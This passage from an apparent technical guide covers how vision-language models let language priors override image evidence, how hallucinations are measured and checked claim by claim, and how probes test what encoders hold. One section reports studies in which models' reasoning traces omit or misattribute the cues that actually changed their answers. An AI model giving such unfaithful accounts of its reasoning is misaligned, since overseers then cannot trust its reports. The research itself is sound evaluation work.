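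The wording of the prompt can matter far more than either cue. With the three LLaVA models, the researchers added a sentence giving the expected answer, "Normally, the *object* is *expected*", before the statement. The image-win rate fell from about 0.74 to between 0.16 and 0.19. The formula had predicted a drop of 13 to 23 points, but the actual drop was 54 to 57, so stating an answer pulls the model towards it beyond the effect of strengthening the prior. An evaluator who mentions the expected answer in the question is therefore mostly testing the effect of mentioning it. Telling the models that the image showed something unusual raised the rate only slightly, to between 0.76 and 0.79.

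The study also has some evidence on where these priors come from. For the WHOOPS statements, the researchers counted how often the expected answer and the image's answer each follow the same words in a large collection of web text. The ratio of the two counts correlated with the strength of the prior at 0.42 to 0.47 across five models, after allowing for how common the answer words are. For colours the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.17, so simple word counts don't account for every kind of prior.

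### Blur that never reaches the model

Many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes most of the blur. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. When Vankadaru and DuTell applied their strongest blur to the full-size pictures, LLaVA-1.5's image-win rate fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68. When they resized the pictures first and then applied the same blur, the rate fell to 0.36. The estimated weight for clarity was 0.06 when they blurred the full-size pictures and 0.31 when they resized first.

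An evaluator who ran only the first version would conclude that image clarity has no effect on LLaVA-1.5. The paper recommends stating blur and noise in pixels of the image as the model receives it. That is harder with commercial models whose image processing is not public, and a finding of no effect in one of those models is difficult to interpret.

### Which part of the picture counts

A picture of a pirate with an eagle also contains a hat, a coat and perhaps a ship. To find out which part of a picture a model relies on when its answer matches the image, Vankadaru and DuTell used a segmentation model to outline the object that contradicts the prior, such as the eagle. This object typically covers about a tenth of the picture. They then edited only the object, everything except the object, or a patch of equal size elsewhere.

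Turning the object grey lowered LLaVA-1.5's margin by 0.47, compared with 0.09 for turning everything else grey and 0.03 for editing the patch elsewhere. On ten of the eleven models, editing the object affected the margin more than editing the rest of the picture, whether the edit was greying, blur or noise. On Gemma 3, this held for blur and noise but not for greying. Editing the patch elsewhere never changed any model's margin by more than 0.13, so the effect does not come from the amount of picture edited.

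These shifts are modest. In the eight models with detailed results, greying the object reversed only 6 to 11% of the cases where the model had followed the image, presumably because a grey eagle is still shaped like an eagle. Greying has a much larger effect when the answer depends on colour. On a set that combined ViLP with the colour conflicts, greying the object moved the LLaVA models' margins 14 to 18 times as much as greying the rest of the image.

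Sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not raise the image-win rate on any of the nine models tested, and cropping the picture to the object lowered the rate on eight of them. The edits helped only when the picture was already degraded. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object raised the rate by 10 to 35 points.

So when a model misreads a clean conflict image, the object was probably not too faint. This fits a utilisation failure, in which the evidence gets through and the prior outweighs it. It doesn't prove one, because a model that cannot recognise eagles would not benefit from a sharper eagle either. (Vankadaru and DuTell also traced the decision through the network and tried to correct it there, with limited success.)

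### Ordinary photographs and default answers

Conflict images are often synthetic, and a model may treat a strange picture differently from an ordinary one. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that these tests assume models can handle such pictures properly, which nobody has verified. They instead looked for conflicts between ordinary images and their captions. In one example, the model has to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The women are playing soccer, but the text suggests volleyball, which some men in the same picture are playing.

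Across 2,839 such items, all five models tested made more errors when the text-only preference for the wrong word was stronger. The WHOOPS results are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of unusual pictures.

Fang and colleagues also asked four of the models follow-up questions about the items on which the picture failed to correct the wrong word. The models confirmed 64 to 93% of the time that the right thing (soccer, say) was in the picture. But they rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16 to 30% of the time, compared with 53 to 61% on items where the picture did correct the word.

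The researchers take this as evidence that ruling out misleading cues is a critical step. However, the right answer was "yes" to every question about the true evidence and "no" to every question about the false statements. A model biased toward answering "yes" would do well on the first kind and badly on the second without using the visual input. This bias may not explain the whole gap, but the design can't rule it out as part of the cause.

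The same problem affects NaturalBench, which pairs each yes-or-no question with two photographs that call for opposite answers. Whatever a model answers without an image is therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate on the photographs that contradicted their text-only answer. This gap doesn't necessarily show a strong language prior, because the text-only answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no" and not an expectation about the object. The object edits also suggest this, since greying the object in these photographs no longer moved the margin more than greying everything else.

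There are two simple remedies for a model's lean towards "yes". One is to measure the lean as the median gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" across all the questions, and subtract it from the gap for each question. The other is to ask every question in both directions and give credit only when both answers are right.

### Illusions the model has seen before

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, used the second remedy to test 15 models on classic visual illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal to people because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Models often answer correctly that the two are equal. Sun and colleagues altered 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making the central circles different sizes. They also made control versions of each picture without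 the misleading surroundings.

| Both answers right (%) | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control, original | Control, altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

R is the change in accuracy on the illusions divided by the change on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 on the controls, so its R is 1.97. It could tell many of the altered circles apart when nothing surrounded them, but almost never inside a familiar illusion. It seems to have recognised the illusion and recalled the textbook answer. An average over the classic and altered versions would hide this, because GPT-5 and both Claude models in the table average about 48%.

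A low R is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-3B already had low accuracy on the classic illusions, so its accuracy could not fall much, and across the study's pictures it gave the same answer to opposite questions 47% of the time. Its score reflects weak vision and default answers more than resistance to illusions. Sun and colleagues conclude that model families fail for different reasons, and the table supports this. However, all the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

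The team also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered versions and fell by 84 on the classic ones. The researchers interpreted this as a switch from recall to visual analysis. But a model analysing the picture should still have answered that the circles in the classic version were equal. The results fit at least as well with GPT-5 changing its default answer from "same" to "different".

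Step 1 of the procedure, the no-image run, would miss this kind of prior because the picture itself triggers the expectation. Without a picture, "Are the two circles the same size?" has no obvious answer. Detecting the prior requires testing the original and altered pictures as a pair.

### When the object is gone and the answer stays

An expectation can also come from the rest of the scene. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) mainly used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in an image. Randomly deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model, by only about 3%. The vision encoder had already passed information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining tokens may still have held much of the deleted tokens' information. The team therefore also edited the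 images themselves.

They took questions where the object really was present and blacked it out, or replaced it with something unrelated:

| Share of "yes" answers on POPE | Original | Object blacked out | Whole box around it blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
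| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

After the replacement, every "yes" is wrong. The language prior alone doesn't explain these answers, because without any image the models showed little preference for "yes" or "no". The surrounding scene most likely leads the models to say "yes". In one of the paper's examples, a model still reports a baseball glove after the glove is gone.

The second column is weaker evidence than it looks, because blacking out only a glove's pixels leaves a glove-shaped outline that the model may be responding to. Blacking out the whole box removes that outline and lowers the "yes" rate much further. Replacement is the cleanest test because it puts something else where the object was.

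The margin between "yes" and "no" shrank after each of these edits, often without changing the answer, so it shows damage that accuracy does not. Offering "unknown" as a third answer helped only in some cases. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time under heavy noise, but never when there was no image.

A conflict image separates answers based on the text from answers based on the object in question, but an answer can also come from the rest of the scene. If a model infers a glove from a baseball field, it is using the image, yet its "yes" is not evidence that a glove is there.

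### Whether examples restore the image's answer

A model that gives the expected answer to a conflict image may be unable to read the picture, or it may have the ability and not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, 2026) separated these two cases by showing models worked examples first. Before asking how many legs a three-legged peacock has, for instance, they might show a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the correct counts. Because the model's weights stay the same, a few examples are unlikely to teach it to see legs, but they can make clear that the task is to count what is visible.

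The tests covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic-sign shapes, the direction an object faces and the relative position of two objects. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 percentage points on conflict images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on conflict images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Four other model families of roughly 30 billion parameters also improved, but their published totals combine both kinds of image.

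Wang and colleagues argue that if the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy would have risen equally on ordinary and altered images. But accuracy on ordinary images was already so high that it had little room to rise, which weakens the argument. The examples, about half of which showed altered pictures, may instead have taught the models to rely less on the typical answer. The leg-counting results suggest this, since the two largest models' accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points. But relying less on the typical answer would not be enough for a model to work out that an altered peacock has three legs rather than one or four. These two models gained 29 to 33 points on the altered animals, so they must have been able to count the legs in many of the pictures they had previously got wrong.

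The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less from the examples, and the 8-billion version got 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in conflict images. The examples also helped less with animals that had four or five legs. When the team removed the prior and asked for counts of 8 to 16 simple shapes, the examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others.

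The vision encoder produces the same vectors for the peacock with or without the examples, so an error that disappears when they are added is good evidence of a utilisation failure. If the error remains, the encoder may have missed the third leg, the language model may be bad at counting, or the prior may be too strong for sixteen examples to overcome.

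## Checking long descriptions and reasoning traces claim by claim

The tests so far score one answer to one question. A long description can make dozens of claims, some from the image and others from the prior. The model also writes each claim with its earlier claims as input, so one mistake can lead to more.

### How earlier words shape later ones

Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, write the probability of a whole description as a product over its claims, c₁ to c_T:

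P(description | I, q) = P(c₁ | I, q) × P(c₂ | I, q, c₁) × … × P(c_T | I, q, c₁, …, c_(T−1))

If a model calls the pirate's eagle a parrot, the word "parrot" becomes part of the input for every later claim. Parrots tend to have bright feathers, so the model is then likely to write "its feathers are red and green" even though the picture shows brown ones. The attention weights at each position also add up to 1, so each new word can reduce the weight on the image tokens.

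*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much each word depended on the image. The average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the output to 0.07 in the second for LLaVA, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra, another open model. Some of this drop is probably harmless, since a sentence that sums up the scene needs little new information from the image. Editing the text gives better evidence that early errors cause later ones. When *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) removed invented objects from the second sentence, fewer invented objects appeared in the sentences after it.

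Models may invent objects in long descriptions because they run out of things they can recognise while the request still calls for a full description, rather than because of length itself. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They first confirmed on 500 photographs that invented objects cluster late in a description. They then cropped each photograph to about a third of its area or, in a separate test, put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. The models tested were old, such as LLaVA-1.5, but if the explanation is right, asking for "more detail" is likely to produce invented detail.

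Newer models show a different pattern. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), people checked about 93,000 sentences from ten captioning models. Errors were rarest in the first sentence, peaked in the second to fourth, and became less common after the sixth. Late sentences were often closing remarks, such as that a scene looks casual and inviting, which contain little that could be wrong. The error rate per claim could therefore still rise while the rate per sentence falls.

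In the same data, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 7.6% of Gemini-3-Pro's contained an error. GPT-5's captions averaged 4.5 sentences. If errors occurred independently across sentences, about 26% of its captions (1 − 0.935^4.5) would contain at least one.

Errors are more common when the pictures are harder and the captions longer. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro write captions averaging over 200 words for 1,000 images, chosen partly because they were likely to produce errors. Annotators found errors in 90% of the captions for film posters, 88% for film frames, 68% for screenshots, 41% for charts and 26% for nature photographs.

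### The older measures: CHAIR and POPE

For years researchers measured these errors with CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture:

CHAIR_I = invented object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

POPE, the yes-or-no benchmark behind the object-removal tests, followed in 2023. Evaluators usually report accuracy and F1, where

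precision = correct "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers ÷ questions about objects that are present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

POPE picks the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that usually accompany those in the picture. The last method tests the model's expectations most directly.

Both measures usually rely on COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object. The measures do not detect wrong colours, counts or positions. COCO has a single category for birds, so CHAIR would not count it as an error if a caption called the eagle a parrot.

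A model can also lower its CHAIR_S score by saying less. Han, Cho and Hong's method cuts a caption off at the first claim with too little support from the image. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 21.9% with ordinary decoding to 10.9%, but CHAIR_I fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%. Much of the drop in CHAIR_S probably comes from the captions being shorter.

More recent evaluations label specific errors. Saito and colleagues label whole sentences and sort errors into types such as number, direction and text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mark the exact words that are wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts invented claims and missing facts separately on 160 images with human-written captions, so a model can't improve its result just by leaving things out.

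### Checking one claim at a time

1. Split the description into atomic claims, each stating one fact. The prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of "He is tall, thin, and pale", which becomes three claims. Replace pronouns, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. Compare each claim with the picture and mark it supported, contradicted or uncheckable. Claims about smells, or about objects too small to make out, are uncheckable.
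3. Ask the model about each claim in a new conversation that contains the image but not the description. Ask in both directions, to allow for a lean towards "yes".
4. Give the model the original prompt without the image, several times, and note which claims turn up anyway.

Step 3 removes the influence of the earlier text. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) found that a model was more accurate when asked separately about objects from its own caption than it had been in the caption. If an error disappears when the model is asked separately, it was probably a utilisation failure.

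With access to a model's probabilities, an evaluator can replace the yes-or-no comparison in step 4 with a score. Han, Cho and Hong compute

E(c) = [log P(c | I, q, h) − log P(c | I₀, q, h)] ÷ n

where h is the text before the claim, n is the number of tokens in the claim, and I₀ is an input of all zeros in place of the image. A positive E means that the image made the claim more likely. It doesn't mean that the claim is true, since a baseball field can make an absent glove more likely too. A true claim can also score near zero, because both runs include the earlier text. Once the description mentions an eagle, "it has a hooked beak" is likely with or without the picture.

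(The same comparison applies to word readings of a model's internal vectors.)

### Ten claims about a pirate

Suppose the prompt is "Describe this picture of a pirate" and the description contains these ten claims. All the results are invented.

| Claim | Compared with the picture | Model's answer when asked separately | Turns up without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is standing on a ship | Supported | Yes | Yes |
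| He wears a black hat | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| There is a chest at his feet | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| An eagle is on his shoulder | Supported | Yes | No |
| The eagle's beak is open | Supported | Yes | No |
| His coat is green | Supported | Yes | No |
| He has an eye patch | Contradicted | No | Yes |
| He is holding a sword | Contradicted | Yes | Yes |
| There are two barrels behind him | Contradicted (there are three) | Yes | No |
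| The air smells of salt | Uncheckable | Not asked | Yes |

Three of the nine checkable claims are wrong, an error rate of 33%. CHAIR would check only for the person, the boat and the bird, which are all present, and report no errors.

The eagle, its open beak and the green coat are the best evidence that the model used the picture, because they are correct and don't appear when the model answers without it. The ship, the hat and the chest are also correct, but could have come from either the picture or the prior. Among the errors, the eye patch and the sword seem to come from the prior, while the barrels seem to be a miscount.

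Asking separately exposed only the eye patch. The model repeated its other two mistakes, so a "yes" in step 3 is weak confirmation.

### Automatic checkers miss realistic errors

Checking by hand is slow, so evaluators often give step 2 to another model. These checkers do much better on planted errors than on real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to mark the wrong words in Gemini-3-Pro's captions. Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1, 0.13, and found about 16% of the wrong words. On errors that another model had planted in corrected captions, the best F1 was 0.66. The two tests ranked the checkers similarly, so planted errors can help evaluators choose a checker but not estimate how many errors it will miss.

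Judging whether a whole sentence is correct is easier. Saito and colleagues scored checkers by AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one (50% is guessing). Gemini-3-Pro scored 76 to 87% on other models' captions and 54% on its own. Some of that drop comes from favouring its own output, as several models did. But no checker exceeded 62% on Gemini-3-Pro's captions, so its errors are also hard to spot.

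Part of the problem may be that the checker shares a prior with the model that wrote the description. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with randomly chosen images and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each sentence. Incorrect sentences received higher probabilities than correct ones. This suggests that the errors are likely text under a language model's prior, so a checker with the same prior may not flag them.

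Describing the image several times doesn't solve this either. Zheng and colleagues described each image with five different prompts, and on average about 70% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared under more than one prompt. An evaluator who trusted whatever the five descriptions agreed on would keep many of the errors.

### Longer reasoning, fewer looks

A reasoning trace is the text that many models write before their final answer. It describes the image and draws conclusions from it, so it has the same weaknesses as a long description.

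In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. Writing out the steps raised average accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics but lowered it by 4.8 in counting objects and 4.6 in locating them. In the traces of reasoning models, remarks about checking the image became steadily rarer as the trace went on, while remarks about checking the logic were most common in the middle.

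Wrong answers also tend to come with longer traces. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports an average of 547 tokens for wrong answers and 418 for correct ones. Harder questions could explain this, because they require more reasoning and produce more mistakes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, avoided that problem by lengthening and shortening traces on the same questions, partly by adjusting the model's internal vectors. As traces got longer, accuracy rose and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths for perception questions than for reasoning questions. Accuracy was lower with an empty trace than with a normal one. The models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters, but the results suggest that some reasoning helps even with perception.

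### When a model says it is looking again

Reasoning traces often contain lines such as "Wait, let me check the image again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the image after writing such a line. They let a model reason about one picture, swapped in a near-identical picture with a different correct answer, added a similar line, and let the model continue. A model that rechecked the image should detect the difference and answer correctly for the new picture. They tested 15 open models on 800 image pairs.

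| Accuracy (%) | No swap | Swap, model continues its trace | Swap, user asks it to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The models did about equally well on both pictures of a pair when they saw them separately, so the new pictures were not the cause. The wording was not the cause either, because accuracy was about the same or lower when the team made the swap at a point where the model had written such a line unprompted.

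The paper describes thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable as their ordinary counterparts. That fits three of the Qwen3-VL pairs, where the thinking model's drop was 2.6 to 2.7 times as large, but the ratio for the other pairs was between 1.1 and 1.8.

The swap leaves the model with a trace that misdescribes the picture, which is common in real requests even though nobody swaps the picture partway through them. The results suggest that a model will rarely catch its own misreading by saying it is looking again. Keeping more of the original trace made this worse, with accuracy for the largest thinking model falling steadily from 88.8% to 34.1%.

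A request from the user restored most of the accuracy, so the models could read the new picture. Some of the recovery may also have come from thinking models starting a fresh trace in the new turn. Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. Too little attention weight on the image is therefore part of the cause, but apparently not all of it.

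Training may change this behaviour. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) presents a model whose attention to the image rises sharply when it writes that it is checking. Attention is only indirect evidence, and a swap test would be more conclusive. Shi and colleagues could not test closed commercial models, which don't allow this kind of intervention.

### Whether the trace mentions what changed the answer

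A trace can also leave out something in the picture that did affect the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two outlined objects was closer to the camera, and added cues that pointed to one answer. When a cue changed the answer, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether the trace gave the cue as a reason. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often mentioned a written hint in the question. They mentioned a hint inside the image less often, and almost never mentioned a thicker outline or an object's position on the left or right.

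When models sorted photographs of birds into water birds and land birds, the background appeared as a reason in 41 to 94% of reasoning traces. Gender appeared as a reason in only 0 to 1% of traces when models judged whether a celebrity's hair was blond in a photograph, although most models did worse on blond men and non-blond women. The researchers suggest that traces tend to include cues that seem reasonable to rely on.

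In the hair result, accuracy differed by at most about 10 points between the two groups, so gender probably changed only a small share of the answers. The photographs weren't in matched pairs, so there was no way to tell which answers it had changed.

Newer models still have the problem. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, added a picture of a simple coloured shape to a programming task with two equally good solutions, one recursive and one iterative, and told the model to look at the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion without a picture and always chose it when shown a red heart.

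Their traces were a poor guide to this influence. (Claude Opus 4.7 produced none.)

| Traces that credit the shape | When it changed the model's choices | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.4% | 74.7% |

GPT-5.4 credited the shape more often when the shape had no effect. The instruction to look at the picture probably contributed to this, because none of GPT-5.4's traces mentioned the shapes when the researchers inserted them without comment.

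The Gemini figures are harder to interpret. The study counted a shape as having an effect if it moved the share of recursive solutions by 10 points over 20 attempts. Gemini used recursion 40% of the time without a picture, so a shape with no effect would pass that threshold about half the time by chance. Some shapes in the first column may therefore belong in the second.

### What a trace is good for

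A correct visual detail in a trace may come from the prior, the question or the model's earlier text. Asadi and colleagues found that traces written without any image look like ordinary ones. Even a detail that came from the image may have played no part in the answer. To find out, an evaluator has to change that detail in the image and see whether the answer changes.

Traces are more useful for finding errors, because an evaluator can check their claims against the picture. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that invented content in a trace made invented content in the answer more likely, and that answers almost always had none when the trace had none. A trace that misreads the picture is therefore a good reason to distrust the answer, whether or not the misreading caused any mistake in it.

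Sudden reversals are another warning sign. Balasubramanian and colleagues found traces in which the model reasoned correctly towards one answer and then gave the other, and these were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer. Reversals were less frequent with cues in the image than with cues in the text, so they are less useful for detecting the influence of image cues, which also tend to be missing from traces.

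## Testing whether the evidence for the right answer was encoded

When a model calls the pirate's eagle a parrot, an evaluator can't tell from the text alone whether this is a representation failure or a utilisation failure. If the model is open, the evaluator can look for evidence of the eagle in its internal vectors. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one fact from those vectors.

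### How to train a probe

1. Collect pictures for which the right answer is known, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run them through the model without changing its weights, and save the vectors at one chosen point, such as the encoder's output.
3. Average the vectors over all the patches, or over those that cover the object, so that each picture gives a single vector v.
4. Train a linear classifier on these vectors. For a yes-or-no question it computes P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·v + b))), where training sets the weights w and the constant b.
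5. Score the classifier on the pictures set aside, and compare the result with the model's own answers.

Researchers keep the classifier simple because a large network might itself learn to recognise eagles from whatever traces of the pixels remain. A linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers already in the vector.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked models whether two circles overlap and how many times two line plots cross. Two small open models got 33% and 38% of the line questions right, when guessing among the three options would give 33%. They got 73% and 84% of the circle questions right. Probes on the encoders' outputs scored at least 99.47% on both tasks, and probes placed after the connector did equally well.

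The probes had an advantage because they trained on thousands of labelled drawings of this kind (8,880 for the circles). Their success shows that the information was encoded, but not that a model without that training could easily have found it. Probes trained on circles that barely overlapped or barely missed each other also scored 100% on easier pairs, but probes trained on the easier pairs did poorly on the close ones.

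### Controls

A high score can come from the probe or its training pictures instead of from anything the model has encoded. Four controls help to rule this out:

| Control | What the evaluator does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Retrains the probe on shuffled answers | The score stays well above guessing |
| Untrained encoder | Trains the same probe on an encoder with random weights | The score is nearly as high as with the real encoder |
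| Broken pairings | Tests the probe on scenes such as a pirate with an eagle, or a parrot in an office | The score drops sharply |
| Text only | Trains a classifier on the words of the question, without the image | It does as well as the probe |

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applies the first control by retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. For most tasks, it also keeps all pictures of an object in either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't score well by recognising objects from its training set.

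In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter version for text models, called a control task. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe that learns such labels is memorising words, so they judged probes by how much more accurate they were on the real task than on the control task. A version for images could give each kind of bird a random label.

Probing an untrained encoder tests whether a probe can succeed using clues that require no learned recognition. Two overlapping circles cover less of the canvas than two separate circles of the same size, so even an encoder with random weights might preserve a difference that a probe can use. The vectors would still contain the information, but the probe's success would not show that the encoder had learned to recognise overlap.

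The last two controls matter most for separating evidence from priors. If every parrot in the training pictures sits on a pirate, a "parrot" probe can score perfectly by detecting hats, but it will also detect a parrot in the eagle picture. A classifier that receives only the words "What colour is the banana?" will answer "yellow" and usually be right, so a colour probe tested on ordinary bananas has to beat that classifier's accuracy.

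Low scores can also mislead, because a linear probe misses information stored in a more complicated form and averaging over patches can blur small details. The 3D study treats scores close to its shuffled-label reference as limited recovery by these probes, which doesn't necessarily mean the information is absent.

### What "encoded" means at each point

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared VLMs' answers with probes on the encoder, after the connector and on the language model's output. An evaluator can also probe the image tokens at any layer in between. A successful probe supports a different conclusion at each point:

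| Where the probe finds the eagle | What "encoded" means there | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | The evidence survived the encoder | The connector may discard it |
| After the connector | The language model received the evidence | The language model may be unable to use it in that form |
| Image tokens inside the language model | The evidence is where the text positions can draw on it | They may not draw on it, or the probe may be detecting the language model's expectations |

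If a probe does better on a later layer than on an earlier one, the layers in between may have rearranged the information into a form that a simple probe can extract, or they may have added the language model's general expectations. Tests on ordinary pictures can't distinguish these two explanations, because the expectations are usually right for such pictures.

Where an evaluator probes the model also affects how they classify an error. Suppose the connector discards the evidence for the eagle. A probe on the encoder detects the eagle, so the error looks like a utilisation failure, but it looks like a representation failure if the evaluator only probes the language model, where the eagle can't be detected.

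### Encoders that do better than the models built on them

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attached each of four vision encoders to the same language model without changing the encoders' weights. They then compared each encoder with the VLM built from it on six tasks.

Most of the encoder tests involved no training. In the three matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four candidates, labelled A to D. The researchers took the encoder's vectors at those points and chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The VLM had to answer the same problem as a multiple-choice question. (For judging depth, the team did train a small network on the encoder's vectors.)

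These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone:

| Accuracy (%) | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
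| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The VLM did little better with the real images than with blank ones, and on two tasks it did worse. The evidence survived the connector, since the same comparisons mostly kept working after it and through the language model's layers. On some tasks, though, performance dropped sharply in the last layer.

Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of adjustable weights each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning either of the other two. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

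The comparison was much easier for the encoder, though, because the researchers specified which patches to compare and how, while the VLM had to find the marks, read the letters and work out what kind of match was required. Fine-tuning increased the language model's attention to the marked points, so finding them was probably part of the difficulty. The encoders also didn't always represent the answer in an accessible form. With SigLIP, another encoder, the similarity test scored 24.8% on matching parts with the same use, which is no better than guessing.

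Sometimes a model encodes the visual evidence, but its answer reflects that evidence only coarsely. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026), models had to judge the slant of dotted surfaces from how the dots shrink and flatten. They mostly answered with the same few numbers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture showed. Yet in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a linear readout could recover the slant from the vectors after the connector.

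Fine-tuning that model on labelled examples cut its average error from 48.3° to 4.7°, and the number of different answers it gave to 400 test pictures rose from 3 to 171. Zhang and colleagues describe the original problem as a failure to turn the evidence into language. The prior may be a preference for round numbers, which are common in text, rather than an expectation about dotted surfaces.

### Details that have no name

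Models seem more likely to leave evidence unused when there is no word for it. In *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models again had to match a marked point or object to one of four candidates. Some targets were things with familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity. Others were things without one, such as the joint between two bicycle tubes, a computer-generated squiggle or an invented face.

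The researchers also compared the image tokens of the target and the candidates at every layer of the language model, and reported the accuracy of the best layer. Like most of Fu and colleagues' tests, this similarity readout requires no training, but it measures what information is available inside the language model rather than in the encoder.

| Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy (%) | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Best-layer readout |
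|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The gap between the readout and the better of the two answers was larger for the nameless targets in all three pairs, though only slightly for faces. The model did much worse on the squiggles when it reasoned in writing. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that it makes up descriptions of what it can't name, and that these descriptions then lead it to wrong answers.

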